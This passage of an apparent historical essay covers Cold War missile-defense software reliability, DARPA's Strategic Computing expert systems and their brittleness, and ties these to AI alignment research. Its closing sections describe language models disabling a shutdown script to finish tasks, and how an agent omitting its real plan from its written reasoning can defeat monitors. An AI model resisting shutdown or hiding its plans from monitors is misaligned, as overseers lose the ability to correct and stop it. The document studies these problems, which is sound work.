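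### Imperfect defenses, large systems and better-paid programmers

Supporters of SDI often replied that a defense does not have to be perfect. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and hoped that a later one would leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack could succeed. This is a different goal from the one President Reagan had described, which was to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", because a defense that only makes an attacker uncertain leaves American cities exposed.

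How much software failure a country can accept depends heavily on what the defense is meant to protect. If 10,000 warheads face three layers of defense, each of which stops 90 percent of whatever reaches it, ten get through. If a shared fault reduces every layer to 50 percent, 1,250 get through, enough to destroy the country, though many missile silos might still survive. Bell Laboratories had made a similar point about Safeguard. Bell's engineers had set the reliability requirements for the earlier Sentinel system, which was meant to defend a wide area, and later realized that a wide range of reliability would have been acceptable for protecting silos.

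Parnas's main conclusion is a much weaker objection to the modest goal, because that goal depends on the attacker being unsure whether the defense would work. But an attacker can respond to that uncertainty by building more missiles, as Parnas and York both expected.

Others pointed to large systems that already worked. Solomon Buchsbaum, a Bell Laboratories executive, told the Senate in 1985 that the telephone network had most of the features that battle management would need. The network is good evidence that millions of lines of code can work together. It does not address Parnas's other premises, because customers test the network every day, engineers repair it while it runs, and a few lost calls do little harm. The Safeguard missile-defense system is a closer comparison, but it never faced a real attack.

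Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, rejected Parnas's view of software altogether. Drawing on nearly fifty years of programming, he argued that software is the most reliable material engineers have, because it never wears out and always gives the same output for the same input under identical conditions. He said commercial programs are full of errors because customers won't pay for better ones. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged version of Microsoft Word would cost nearly $2,000 instead of about $200, and argued that a government could afford the equivalent for its national survival.

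Halpern is right that cheap office software is poor evidence of what a government could buy. His definition of dependability as consistency, rather than the "ability to guess what I want", is less helpful. A program with a wrong specification will give the same wrong answer every time, and in a surprise attack it has to do something close to guessing what its owners would have wanted.

Halpern also argued that the calculations were familiar. Space agencies routinely predict the paths of falling objects, and he saw little need for new software to do the same with warheads. That seems correct for the path of a single object, but identifying which objects are warheads is harder. He dealt with decoys largely by changing the assumed enemy to a state such as North Korea or Iran, which he thought would lack good ones for some years. This greatly shortens the specification and makes a reasonable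 case for a small defense. However, Slayton, as Cimbala quotes her, thinks that today's defenses face "greater informational complexity" despite fewer missiles, because the threats are more varied and come from more regions.

### Borning on computers and launch decisions

Most of SDI had not yet been built when Parnas wrote. In 1987, Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, asked whether anyone should trust the warning and command computers that both superpowers already used. The question was most urgent under a launch-on-warning policy, because a false alarm could lead directly to a nuclear strike.

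Borning reviewed NORAD's false alarms along with failures in civilian systems. In 1979, for instance, operators shut down five nuclear reactors after engineers found an error in a program that predicted how the plants would survive an earthquake. The program should have ignored plus and minus signs when it added a set of numbers, but it kept them, so +5 and −5 would have come to zero instead of ten. He also cited an estimate that each correction to a program has a 20 to 50 percent chance of adding a new error. At those rates, removing 1,000 errors would take 1,250 to 2,000 corrections, assuming programmers could find them all.

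Borning chose these examples because the systems had failed, so they cannot show how often such systems fail. They are better evidence of the causes, since designers had repeatedly overlooked something or small human mistakes had combined in a way nobody expected.

He used a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin to show what reliability calculations can miss. Garwin wanted the United States to be able to launch about 50 missiles on satellite warning alone if its submarines became vulnerable. The missiles could take off unarmed and wait for a coded command. Garwin calculated the chance that random noise would imitate a 20-digit launch code. With 1,000 random signals a minute, it works out to about five in a trillion per year.

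Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it addressed the wrong danger. The plan would abandon dual phenomenology because it would not require radar to confirm an attack. The Soviet Union might also see 50 missiles approaching and retaliate, because it could not know they were unarmed. Earnest's colleagues had run into the same problem with BOMARC in the 1950s. A wrongly used test switch could have launched missiles, however unlikely it was that noise would launch them.

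Borning saw a greater risk of nuclear war from a computer error during a crisis than from an isolated error in calm times. In calm times, he believed, people had enough time and other evidence to catch an error. In a crisis, officers would be readier to believe a warning, and each side might react to the other's alerts. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports in one night. The jets reported over Turkey were swans, and the other three reports were also wrong or had innocent explanations.

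Borning thought a country that adopted launch on warning would almost certainly turn it on only during a crisis. To him, adopting such a policy meant admitting that the warning systems were not fully reliable while planning to depend on them just when the greatest caution was needed. SDI's director, James Abrahamson, had suggested to Congress that important parts of a missile defense should be put under automatic control only in a crisis. Borning replied that a crisis was the worst possible time for the defense to activate by accident.

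He concluded that it would be irresponsible for either country to adopt weapons or policies that assume its computers will work without failure. Given the consequences of a failure, he thought serious doubt was reason enough, without proof that the computers would fail, and nobody could remove that doubt by testing both countries' systems on high alert. He thought better equipment would help, but the lasting solutions were political. He discussed Bruce Blair's proposal that the United States wait 24 hours before retaliating. This policy would rely much less on computers, but the American command system might not survive that long.

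### What proofs and AI-written code change

When Borning wrote, researchers had proved simple compilers correct, but they were far from being able to do the same for a program that analyzed satellite data in real time. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof for seL4, the central part of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. AI systems have since greatly reduced the effort such work takes, as they can write very large programs and produce long proofs that a separate program checks step by step.

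This progress weakens the premises that programmers cannot write millions of lines of code without leaving thousands of mistakes and that proofs only work for small programs. It also answers part of Parnas's point about discontinuity, because a proof can cover all of a program's states, while a tester can try only some of them. It strengthens Halpern's position too, since he explained the absence of robust software mainly by its cost.

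The difficulty with specifications remains. In symbols, a typical proof of correctness establishes that

$$\text{for every input } x: \quad A(x) \Rightarrow S(x, P(x))$$

Here $P$ is the program, $A$ is what the designers assumed about its inputs and surroundings, and $S$ is what they required it to do. The proof does not cover inputs that break the assumptions in $A$, and it cannot show that $S$ was the right requirement. Borning therefore preferred to call it a proof of "relative consistency". A proof that Patriot would track its targets during eight hours of running could have been valid, but it would not have applied to the battery at Dhahran, which ran for more than 100 hours.

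AI could help people write better specifications by devising more attack scenarios and pointing out gaps. But it cannot measure a decoy the enemy has kept secret, and a million simulated battles may all contain the same wrong assumption. Faster programming also cannot replace a realistic test. An AI system might be able to rewrite the software during a half-hour attack, but commanders would then have to rely on an untested change.

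Proving software correct is most useful where people can state exactly what it should do. The Eastport Study Group suggested doing this for the code that controls the release of weapons, and keeping that code as simple as possible. A rule that no weapon may fire without a valid order is short enough for a commander to read and agree to. Nobody has an equally exact definition of how a warhead would appear to a sensor among decoys built to resemble it.

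## Strategic Computing and military expert systems

With Strategic Computing, DARPA hoped to handle surprises in battle by giving computers the knowledge of human specialists. Parnas objected that nobody was a specialist in defending against a nuclear attack. But many people knew how to scout a route, fly a fighter or run a fleet, and DARPA built its three showcase applications around those jobs.

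### What DARPA promised

In its October 1983 plan for Strategic Computing, DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It promised computers that could plan, reason, see, understand speech and carry out complex tasks with little or no human help. This would give people more time to set objectives and make the most important judgments.

| | Autonomous land vehicle | Pilot's associate | Naval battle management |
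|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Scout up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h | Watch over a fighter's systems, advise the pilot and take over routine chores | Predict the enemy's intentions and propose plans to a carrier group's commander |
| Part left to a person | Setting the destination and limits on the route | Tactics and strategy, and agreeing beforehand what the system may do by itself | Choosing among the proposed plans |
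| Rules needed | About 6,500 | Several thousand just to monitor the basic flight systems | About 20,000 |

Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules on average and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. The land vehicle would have to apply 7,000 a second, using computers that weighed no more than 500 pounds and drew less than a kilowatt. It would also need vision to navigate. DARPA mentioned a university robot that navigated corridors but needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved.

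The naval system left the most to a person, at least formally. It would rank its guesses about the enemy's intentions, simulate the likely result of each possible response, and explain its reasoning. After the commander chose a response, the system would write the operation plan, send it out, and compare events with its forecast. After each phase of the fighting, it would revise its own rules based on the results. DARPA presented this as an advantage, but it would have made the system harder to judge, because a commander who had learned how it behaved in one phase would be using a slightly different system in the next.

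The pilot's associate would act on its own in situations the pilot had specified in advance. For instance, if a wing was damaged, it might reset the controls to the sensitivity the pilot preferred. Associates in different aircraft would automatically exchange some of what they learned, which could quickly spread wrong lessons as well as useful ones.

DARPA acknowledged that commanders were worried about autonomous systems during the shift from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire may change quickly. It took this worry as a reason to build more capable computers, while a more cautious agency might have concluded that some decisions should stay with people. Its accuracy targets were also modest for a system that would advise a commander in battle. The naval system's program for sorting and retrieving written messages had to be right at least 95 percent of the time, which would permit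 up to 50 errors a day for a carrier group handling a hypothetical 1,000 messages daily.

### How an expert system can be confidently wrong

An expert system keeps its rules in a "knowledge base", separate from the program that applies them. Engineers interview specialists and write what they say as if-then rules. The program applies the rules that match the facts of a case and may use their conclusions as facts for further rules.

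Suppose a ship uses four rules to classify aircraft on its radar. The specialist who supplied the rules also rated the certainty of each conclusion from 0 to 1.

1. If the aircraft sends a valid friendly code, it is friendly (1.0).
2. If it is flying level inside a civilian airway, it is an airliner (0.9).
3. If it is outside every airway and sends no code, it is hostile (0.7).
4. If it is descending toward the ship, it is hostile (0.8).

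An aircraft appears at 33,000 feet, flying level along an airway. Only rule 2 applies, and the system correctly reports an airliner with a certainty of 0.9.

Then an electrical fire breaks out on another airliner. Its transponder fails, and the crew leave the airway and descend toward the nearest airport, which happens to lie beyond the ship. Rules 3 and 4 both apply. MYCIN, a well-known Stanford program for diagnosing infections, combined two rules that supported the same conclusion by adding the second certainty to the first in proportion to the doubt that remained. With that method, the system gets

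$$0.7 + 0.8 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.94$$

and reports a hostile aircraft with a certainty of 0.94, higher than for the case it got right.

All the facts were correct and each rule is reasonable on its own, but none covered aircraft in distress. One fire caused the missing code, the departure from the airway and the descent. The formula counted them as separate pieces of evidence, much as Ward Edwards's scheme for judging the risk of war would have counted several reports from one faulty machine. The 0.94 measures how strongly the rules support the answer, with no allowance for the chance that they do not cover the case.

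DARPA had hoped to cure the brittleness of expert systems, which go from right answers to wrong ones on unfamiliar cases without any loss of confidence. A person who meets such a case often hesitates, which warns others to be careful.

DARPA's main answer was that expert systems could "explain" themselves, unlike ordinary programs, which it compared to black boxes. If the officer in this example asked why the system had reported a hostile aircraft, it could show him rules 3 and 4 and the facts that matched them. He might then notice that an airliner in trouble would look the same, and hold his fire. If he saw only the word "hostile" and a number, he would have nothing specific to question. Such an explanation can therefore give him a practical way to use his formal authority to override the system.

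DARPA also expected people to be able to change the rules quickly. They could add a fifth rule, about aircraft in distress, that same afternoon, whereas programmers had needed days to correct the radar that lost four aircraft at once. The new rule would help the next time an airliner was on fire, but an enemy pilot who knew about it could switch off his transponder and imitate a burning airliner.

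A more basic weakness of explanations is that they list the rules the system used, while in an unforeseen case the problem is a missing rule. The officer has to think of that rule himself, so he still needs the specialist's knowledge that the system was supposed to provide. Reading an explanation also takes time. At two seconds per rule, he would need nearly four hours to read the rules that the land vehicle was meant to apply in one second. A good explanation would show only the few that mattered, but then he would depend on the program to select them.

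### What defense evaluators wrote

The Pentagon asked a Defense Science Board task force to find military uses for the new technology. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had helped develop one of the first expert systems, led the task force. Its report, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), supported DARPA's choice of specific applications to drive the research, but also described how far laboratory systems fell short of what battle would require.

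| | Laboratory demonstration | Life-or-death use |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the database | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Rules | 100 | 10,000 |
| Time to respond | 1 day | 1 second |

Faster computers could close much of the gap in response time, but people would still have to collect the missing rules. The task force remarked dryly that this required "nothing more than a full rational understanding of the human behavior" being copied. It reported that expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule to build. At that price, the naval system's 20,000 rules would cost $20 million. The task force thought that gathering the rules might cost more than all the other hardware and software together.

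The task force also warned the rest of the Board against several misconceptions about DARPA's plan. It said that nobody knew how to build the vision, speech or situation assessment that the three applications needed. Computer scientists could solve toy problems in these areas and hoped to extend their methods to real ones. The task force also disagreed that slow hardware was holding the work back. It expected the methods of machine intelligence to be the slowest part, followed by building and debugging very large programs.

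John Cushman, a retired Army general on the task force, raised a more fundamental problem in a signed appendix. Expert systems had done well in fields such as medicine, where specialists had learned from long practice. Cushman wrote that modern warfare on land, at sea and in the air had no real experts, because nobody had experienced it. His argument extends Parnas's objection from nuclear attack to large conventional battles. Cushman proposed using highly realistic war simulations to create experts, then turning their knowledge into rules. Officers could become very good at the simulation this way, but their rules would be only as reliable as its designers' assumptions about the enemy.

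The task force considered whether operators would accept such systems. It expected development to take a long time and wanted the services to use that time to train people, above all in the systems' limits. It worried that officers changed posts too often for this training to last. Cushman suggested that commanders begin by automating simple jobs that sergeants did and move on to harder ones as they gained experience. A panel on aircraft likewise preferred to start with maintenance records and flight planning. It doubted that the technology for combining data from many sensors and automating cockpit decisions would be ready for any aircraft designed in the 1980s.

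The task force was less consistent about how much people should intervene. In an appendix on jamming enemy radars and radios, Robert Everett and James Croke wrote that the work would need some human judgment, but too much would take too much time. They said users would have to train the system and then trust it with most of the planning. Everett, by then president of MITRE, had co-written the 1957 paper on SAGE that reserved tactical judgment for people.

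In a separate letter, Everett was much more skeptical of DARPA's aims. He was troubled by the goal of replacing the most expert people and wanted to start with the most numerous and least expert, whose work was better understood. He thought military organizations survived surprises because people improvised, so an automated system should keep enough people to do that. He called the idea that AI might solve problems people did not understand "unreasonable and dangerous". He compared a good pilot's associate to a horse, which needs training and simple instructions but handles the details of its own movement.

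Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's System/360 computers, supported Everett in another letter. Brooks reported that a year of inquiry had turned up only two or perhaps three expert systems in operational use. He liked the pilot's associate, provided that the Air Force put a modest version into real aircraft early and improved it from experience. He thought the land vehicle was the most doubtful of the three because machine vision was so far from what it needed. He also thought battle management was a poor choice, writing that "the mind of the commander should be the last target for replacement."

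Brooks and Everett objected mainly that the technology was not ready, but their advice would also have made the systems safer. People can check a program that does a well-understood job, and they find its errors sooner if they use it every day.

### The critique from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The best-known opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR grew out of an electronic discussion group that formed in October 1981 at Xerox's Palo Alto research center among people worried about nuclear war and the role of computers in it.

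In 1984 three members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility published a critique of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan. They were Severo Ornstein, an engineer who had helped build the ARPANET; Brian Smith, a computer scientist; and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied how people use machines. They mainly argued that an AI system, like any other computer system, may act inappropriately in situations its designers did not anticipate, so they opposed using such systems for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. They also thought DARPA was encouraging a false sense of security by offering AI as a remedy for the uncertainty of war.

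DARPA and its critics agreed that computers fail when something unexpected happens. DARPA concluded that the military needed more flexible computers. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied, in effect, that a more flexible program still depends on what its designers thought of, and that the military should not find out what they had missed by trusting the program with the most dangerous decisions.

CPSR also raised objections about how the machines would be used. Its members asked whether the land vehicle, officially a scout, would soon become a robot tank. They also asked who would program its rules for opening fire, and how it would recognize friendly troops, or women and children in its path.

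The suspicion about the robot tank was well founded. In the introduction to its plan, DARPA had imagined autonomous vehicles on "complex, far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions". In an appendix to the Defense Science Board report, Charles Herzfeld, a former director of DARPA's predecessor, and two colleagues proposed arming an autonomous scout with anti-armor missiles or other weapons so that it could find, identify and attack targets. They presented this largely as a way to keep soldiers out of enemy fire. The task force as a whole could not agree on how useful autonomous vehicles would be in combat.

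CPSR's members also linked the program to President Reagan's missile defense program, and some critics suspected that it was secretly funding missile defense. Roland and Shiman trace this impression partly to the two programs' timing, their similar names and DARPA's involvement in both. They report that Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, privately did not expect missile defense to work and was glad to hand the missile defense projects to another office. But the critics had some grounds for the link, because DARPA had listed missile defense among the later uses of its battle-management software.

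William Perry and Duane Adams examined this connection in an appendix for the Defense Science Board. They found that missile defense did not appear to need machine intelligence for its main tasks, such as tracking warheads and assigning weapons, which ordinary programs could do faster. But they wrote that the computers, once switched on, had to be able to work without human intervention. If they were right, the critics had overestimated the importance of AI to missile defense, but their concern about leaving people out of the decision applied just as much to conventional software.

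### The replies

Cooper handled the question of human control badly at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on missile defense. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked how much time there would be to decide whether to fire, and whether the president could realistically take part. Cooper called the question hypothetical and one of Tsongas's arguments spurious, and he accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden answered that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want such a man in charge of the program. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's members felt the same way about Strategic Computing.

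The Defense Science Board task force accepted that many programs had become too complex for any one person to understand, and it offered a more technical answer. It suggested building expert systems to translate finished code back into a form people could inspect, and hoped this would help answer critics of unmanageably complex systems. Such a tool might well catch careless or malicious changes, but it would be less useful against the problem Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had described, because a program can match its documentation and still lack a rule for a case it needs to handle.

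In July 1985, *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science journal, published a long assessment of the program by Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at the Xerox center where CPSR had begun. Stefik judged the program ambitious and flawed but basically sound. He was assessing it as research, and one can accept his judgment without accepting that the results should control weapons. An expert system might fail less often than the rigid programs it replaced and still be unfit for decisions in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

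Most computer scientists did not join the opposition. Roland and Shiman attribute this largely to money, because DARPA paid for the program with new funds instead of taking them from existing projects. Researchers doubted many of DARPA's claims but seemed to regard the exaggeration as DARPA's problem. Opposition from CPSR improved the program's standing in the Pentagon. Japan's program to build intelligent computers alarmed Congress, which readily paid for DARPA's. Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year. Cooper and his colleagues had visited Japan and thought it was far behind, but he later admitted to using the Japanese threat "unabashedly" to win support.

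### The land vehicle on the test track

The autonomous land vehicle gave outsiders the clearest view of how the technology performed. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it near Denver. It was a white fiberglass box on eight wheels that used a video camera, and later a laser scanner, to find the road. Roland and Shiman record the results of its main tests.

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
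| May 1985 | Follow about a kilometer of mostly straight paved road, driving blind for no more than a quarter of it | Covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, 870 of them guided by the camera |
| November 1985 | Up to 10 km/h on straight road, a sharp curve at 3 km/h and a turnaround, with no blind driving | Passed, but often behaved erratically |
| Summer 1987 | Drive across country on a route it chose from map data | Avoided gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes |
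| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h and avoid obstacles on the road | Averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h |

The vehicle averaged about 3.5 km/h on its first run, slower than most people walk. According to DARPA, this was still 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. Within two and a half years, its average speed had quadrupled and it could drive off-road. This was real progress, but the speed was still far below the 60 km/h in DARPA's plan.

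Between demonstrations, the engineers encountered brittleness almost daily. The vision system behaved differently from month to month and sometimes from one test to the next. It could distinguish pavement from the dirt beside it until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. In the fall, the lower sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface and interfered with the system. Shadows and fresh asphalt patches caused trouble too. At Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers were developing vision software on a smaller vehicle, the program sometimes identified tree trunks as roads because of their sharp, straight edges.

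The engineers had expected to find one good method for following a road. Their first method worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed the ground was flat, so it failed on hills. A third method handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers. In 1991, the Carnegie Mellon group still believed that no single system could handle every kind of road.

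These failures strongly support the central claim of Ornstein, Smith and Suchman because they happened on a short, familiar track with no enemy trying to deceive the camera. They are weaker evidence about expert systems, because most were failures of vision, and better rules for planning a route would not have helped the vehicle recognize a shadow.

DARPA's schedule made the brittleness worse. The agency kept adding public demonstrations, and Martin Marietta could not let one fail, so its engineers wrote software for the next test and avoided risky new methods. One program for avoiding obstacles was so specialized that it worked only on roads, and the company that wrote it could not even test it in a parking lot. A successful demonstration was therefore little evidence of how the vehicle would perform anywhere else.

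### The cockpit and the fleet

Unlike the land vehicle, the other two applications had customers. The Air Force put money and staff into the pilot's associate, and the Navy did the same for battle management. The associate also benefited from DARPA's research on speech recognition, one of the few areas where the program met its numerical goals and passed its results to an application. But no American fighter entered service with the complete assistant that DARPA had described in 1983.

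Roland and Shiman consider the Navy's work at Pacific Fleet headquarters the most successful of the original applications. Its main expert system, FRESH, helped the staff track which ships were ready and find replacements for those that were not. The staff used the test version as they would a finished system and worked closely with DARPA and a naval laboratory to improve it.

This was closer to what Everett and Brooks had recommended than to DARPA's original plan. FRESH did staff work in an office, on a subject the Navy understood well. If it suggested an unsuitable ship, an officer who knew the fleet had time to notice and choose another. The fleet's experience is encouraging for expert systems used this way, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a commander under attack could have judged a computer's guess about the enemy's intentions.

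### Why the projects ended

A DARPA panel visited Denver on November 6, 1987, the day after the land vehicle's most successful demonstration. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's work but complained that the program was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and white, and would be an easy target. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, days after its chief supporter, Clinton Kelly, left the agency.

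Roland and Shiman attribute the vehicle's cancellation to money, performance and changes of staff. Nobody appears to have canceled it because it might one day have hurt the wrong people. The same is true of the wider program. By the end of 1985 DARPA had spent over $100 million on 92 projects, but nearly everyone who had planned them had left, and nobody was formally in charge. Cooper wanted the applications to determine the research, while Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, wanted to develop the underlying technology and let applications follow. They never settled the matter. Budget cuts followed in 1986, and DARPA gradually shifted its interest to very fast computers for science and engineering.

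Brittleness influenced some decisions as an engineering problem. Saul Amarel, who took over Kahn's office in 1985, doubted that one general-purpose expert system could serve many tasks, because expert systems worked poorly outside the setting they were built for. He moved the research toward systems designed for particular jobs. This probably made the systems more reliable, but he was trying to get working products out of the program rather than to answer its critics.

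DARPA's criteria for choosing the applications support the same conclusion. Its plan lists eight criteria, including military value, usefulness to researchers, a balance among the services and the chance of passing the results on to them. One is whether the technology would still perform when engineers scaled it up from the laboratory. None covers how much harm an application could do if it made a mistake, or how a person would stop it.

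The Defense Science Board stressed that the program was meant to demonstrate technology and that the services would have to develop any usable systems themselves, so DARPA could reasonably have left detailed safety rules to them. This was only a partial excuse, because the services would then have inherited machines whose designers had already decided how much a person could see and how quickly he had to act. The land vehicle carried no weapons, and DARPA canceled it before anyone had to decide whether to arm it.

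## Concerns that reappear in current AI alignment debates

Several worries about SAGE, NORAD and Strategic Computing have returned in AI alignment research. Alignment researchers mostly study language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and from further training on their answers. Companies increasingly use these models as agents that write code, operate other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of today's researchers quote warnings from 1960, while others seem to have found the same problems in their own experiments rather than in the older record.

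### Human safeguards and scalable oversight

When NORAD's equipment falsely showed missiles in June 1980, Brown's "human safeguards" worked because officers could check satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty device. People who supervise AI agents need a similarly independent view of what the agents are doing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers often assign one AI model to monitor another that is acting as an agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting, so that it can stop the agent before it does harm.

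In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring AI systems possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected in May, according to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

NORAD's officers could check a warning against radars that did not depend on the faulty device. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may lack an independent source, because the agent writes that text itself. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in ten. If they fail independently, both will miss the same action only one time in 100. But if both rely on the agent's reasoning, and the agent leaves out its real plan, the second monitor will miss the same actions as the first.

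The officers also understood what they were checking. Anyone on duty could see that 2,020 missiles on one screen and none on another made no sense. But a supervisor may not be able to tell whether a long program written by an AI system contains a serious flaw, even with plenty of time. Scalable oversight is an attempt to solve that problem. Bainbridge described a version of the problem in 1983, for people supervising industrial plants.

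Operators also often have little time. Getto gives the example of an operator who has to approve a thousand military targets in a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than 29 seconds for each.

AISI seems to have reached its concern through present-day AI work. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, universities and non-profit groups for the May warning in *Loss of Oversight*. They also reviewed earlier literature and may have picked up some older ideas there.

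### Wiener's warning about the wrong purpose

Most of the fears recorded during the Cold War were about machines that broke down, misread something or met a situation their programmers had not foreseen. People in the defense programs rarely discussed a machine that works exactly as designed but pursues an aim its designers would regret. Parnas came close to this concern when he wrote about mistaken specifications, but he mainly worried that programmers would be wrong about the facts of a Soviet attack.

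This is probably due in large part to the machines' narrow tasks. Officers decided when SAGE should send an interceptor, and even with DARPA's naval system, the commander would have chosen the plan.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and later refused to do military research. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago that *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and become both effective and dangerous.

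His main example was a program that learned to play checkers. A simple program of this kind scores each possible move by adding up features of the position it leads to:

$$\text{score} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \cdots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f$ measures a feature, such as a lead in pieces or freedom to move, and each $w$ is that feature's weight. A learning program also uses past games to calculate which weights would have best fitted the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Although the programmers had chosen the features, they could not foresee the strategy.

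Wiener thought governments might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country.

Suppose a war game awards ten points for each enemy missile base destroyed and deducts one point for each city lost. A plan that destroys 50 bases and loses 40 cities scores 460, while keeping the peace scores zero. A machine that chose the first plan would be working as designed, so an engineer would find no faults in it.

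He compared this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

Wiener also warned that people who use a machine that acts too fast for them to step in "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. He added that the power to stop a machine is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. NORAD's officers had a similar problem while they had no display of their own outgoing warnings.

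### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In the part of his reply reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

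Samuel's argument answers Wiener's suggestion that machines might come to dominate their makers, but it largely fails to address the problem of purposes. In the story of the monkey's paw, the danger comes from the man's wish, and the paw needs no will of its own. Samuel was also right that his program followed his rules, but a programmer who writes a rule for learning from games may still have little idea what the program will do after thousands of games.

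Wiener had earlier sounded more like Samuel. In a 1952 paper, he described the dangers of machines as only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". But Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows that he had raised the problem of purposes even before that. In a 1949 essay that *The New York Times* commissioned but never printed, he warned that machines would do what people asked for, which might not be what people should have asked for.

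Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in the abstract of an article for social scientists (Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*). He had not changed his mind almost twenty years later, when he commented on Wiener's 1952 paper. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. But in a letter filed with a revised version of *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel thought that recent progress would have made Wiener worry much more.

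The computers of 1981 were a weak test of Wiener's fears because few chose plans and carried them out. Samuel himself noted that people used computers mainly to store and process information.

Alignment researchers cite Wiener. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a paper on how machines could learn people's goals with Wiener's warning to be sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one we want. This is the clearest link between the period and current alignment work, although Wiener was a critic outside the defense programs.

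### From override to corrigibility

A NORAD operator who distrusted a display might have lacked the time, information or authority to override it, but the machine would not have resisted, because it had no plan that an override would disrupt. Alignment researchers worry that a capable AI system might not be corrigible, meaning that it might not accept correction and shutdown.

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, explains that a system that plans toward a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it usually can't reach the goal afterward. The system does not need to fear death or want power to have this reason. In Samuel's terms, staying switched on would be a subsidiary intention, derived from a goal that the programmer specified.

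Rewarding the system for shutting down does not easily solve this. If the reward is too small, the system still does better by staying on, and if it is too large, the system has an incentive to alarm people into switching it off.

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the system uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine is considering a plan whose value to people is $U$, and it can either act at once or let a person decide. If the person approves every good plan and stops every bad one, then

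$$E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U], 0)$$

The left side is the average value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the value the machine gets by choosing between acting and switching itself off. If the machine estimates an 80 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −30, acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$ on average. Waiting raises the average to 8, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad.

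The result depends on the machine being uncertain and the person judging well. If the machine is certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting. A supervisor who stops every bad plan but also blocks 80 percent of good ones reduces the value of waiting to $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.6$, so a machine maximizing expected value would do better to ignore him. A supervisor who approves everything adds no information, and the volunteers in the Army's experiment moved toward doing this when traffic was heavy.

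There is some evidence that current systems can interfere with a shutdown. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that several language models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of simple math problems. The models may have given too much weight to the instruction to finish the task, so this does not show that they valued staying on. The effect on an operator trying to stop them would be the same in either case.

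Corrigibility researchers appear to have come to study off switches independently of the earlier defense research. They start from theories of how an ideal agent would choose, while the defense engineers started from switches, telephone lines and crews and had no machine that could work out the advantages of staying on.

### Command posts and teams of AI agents

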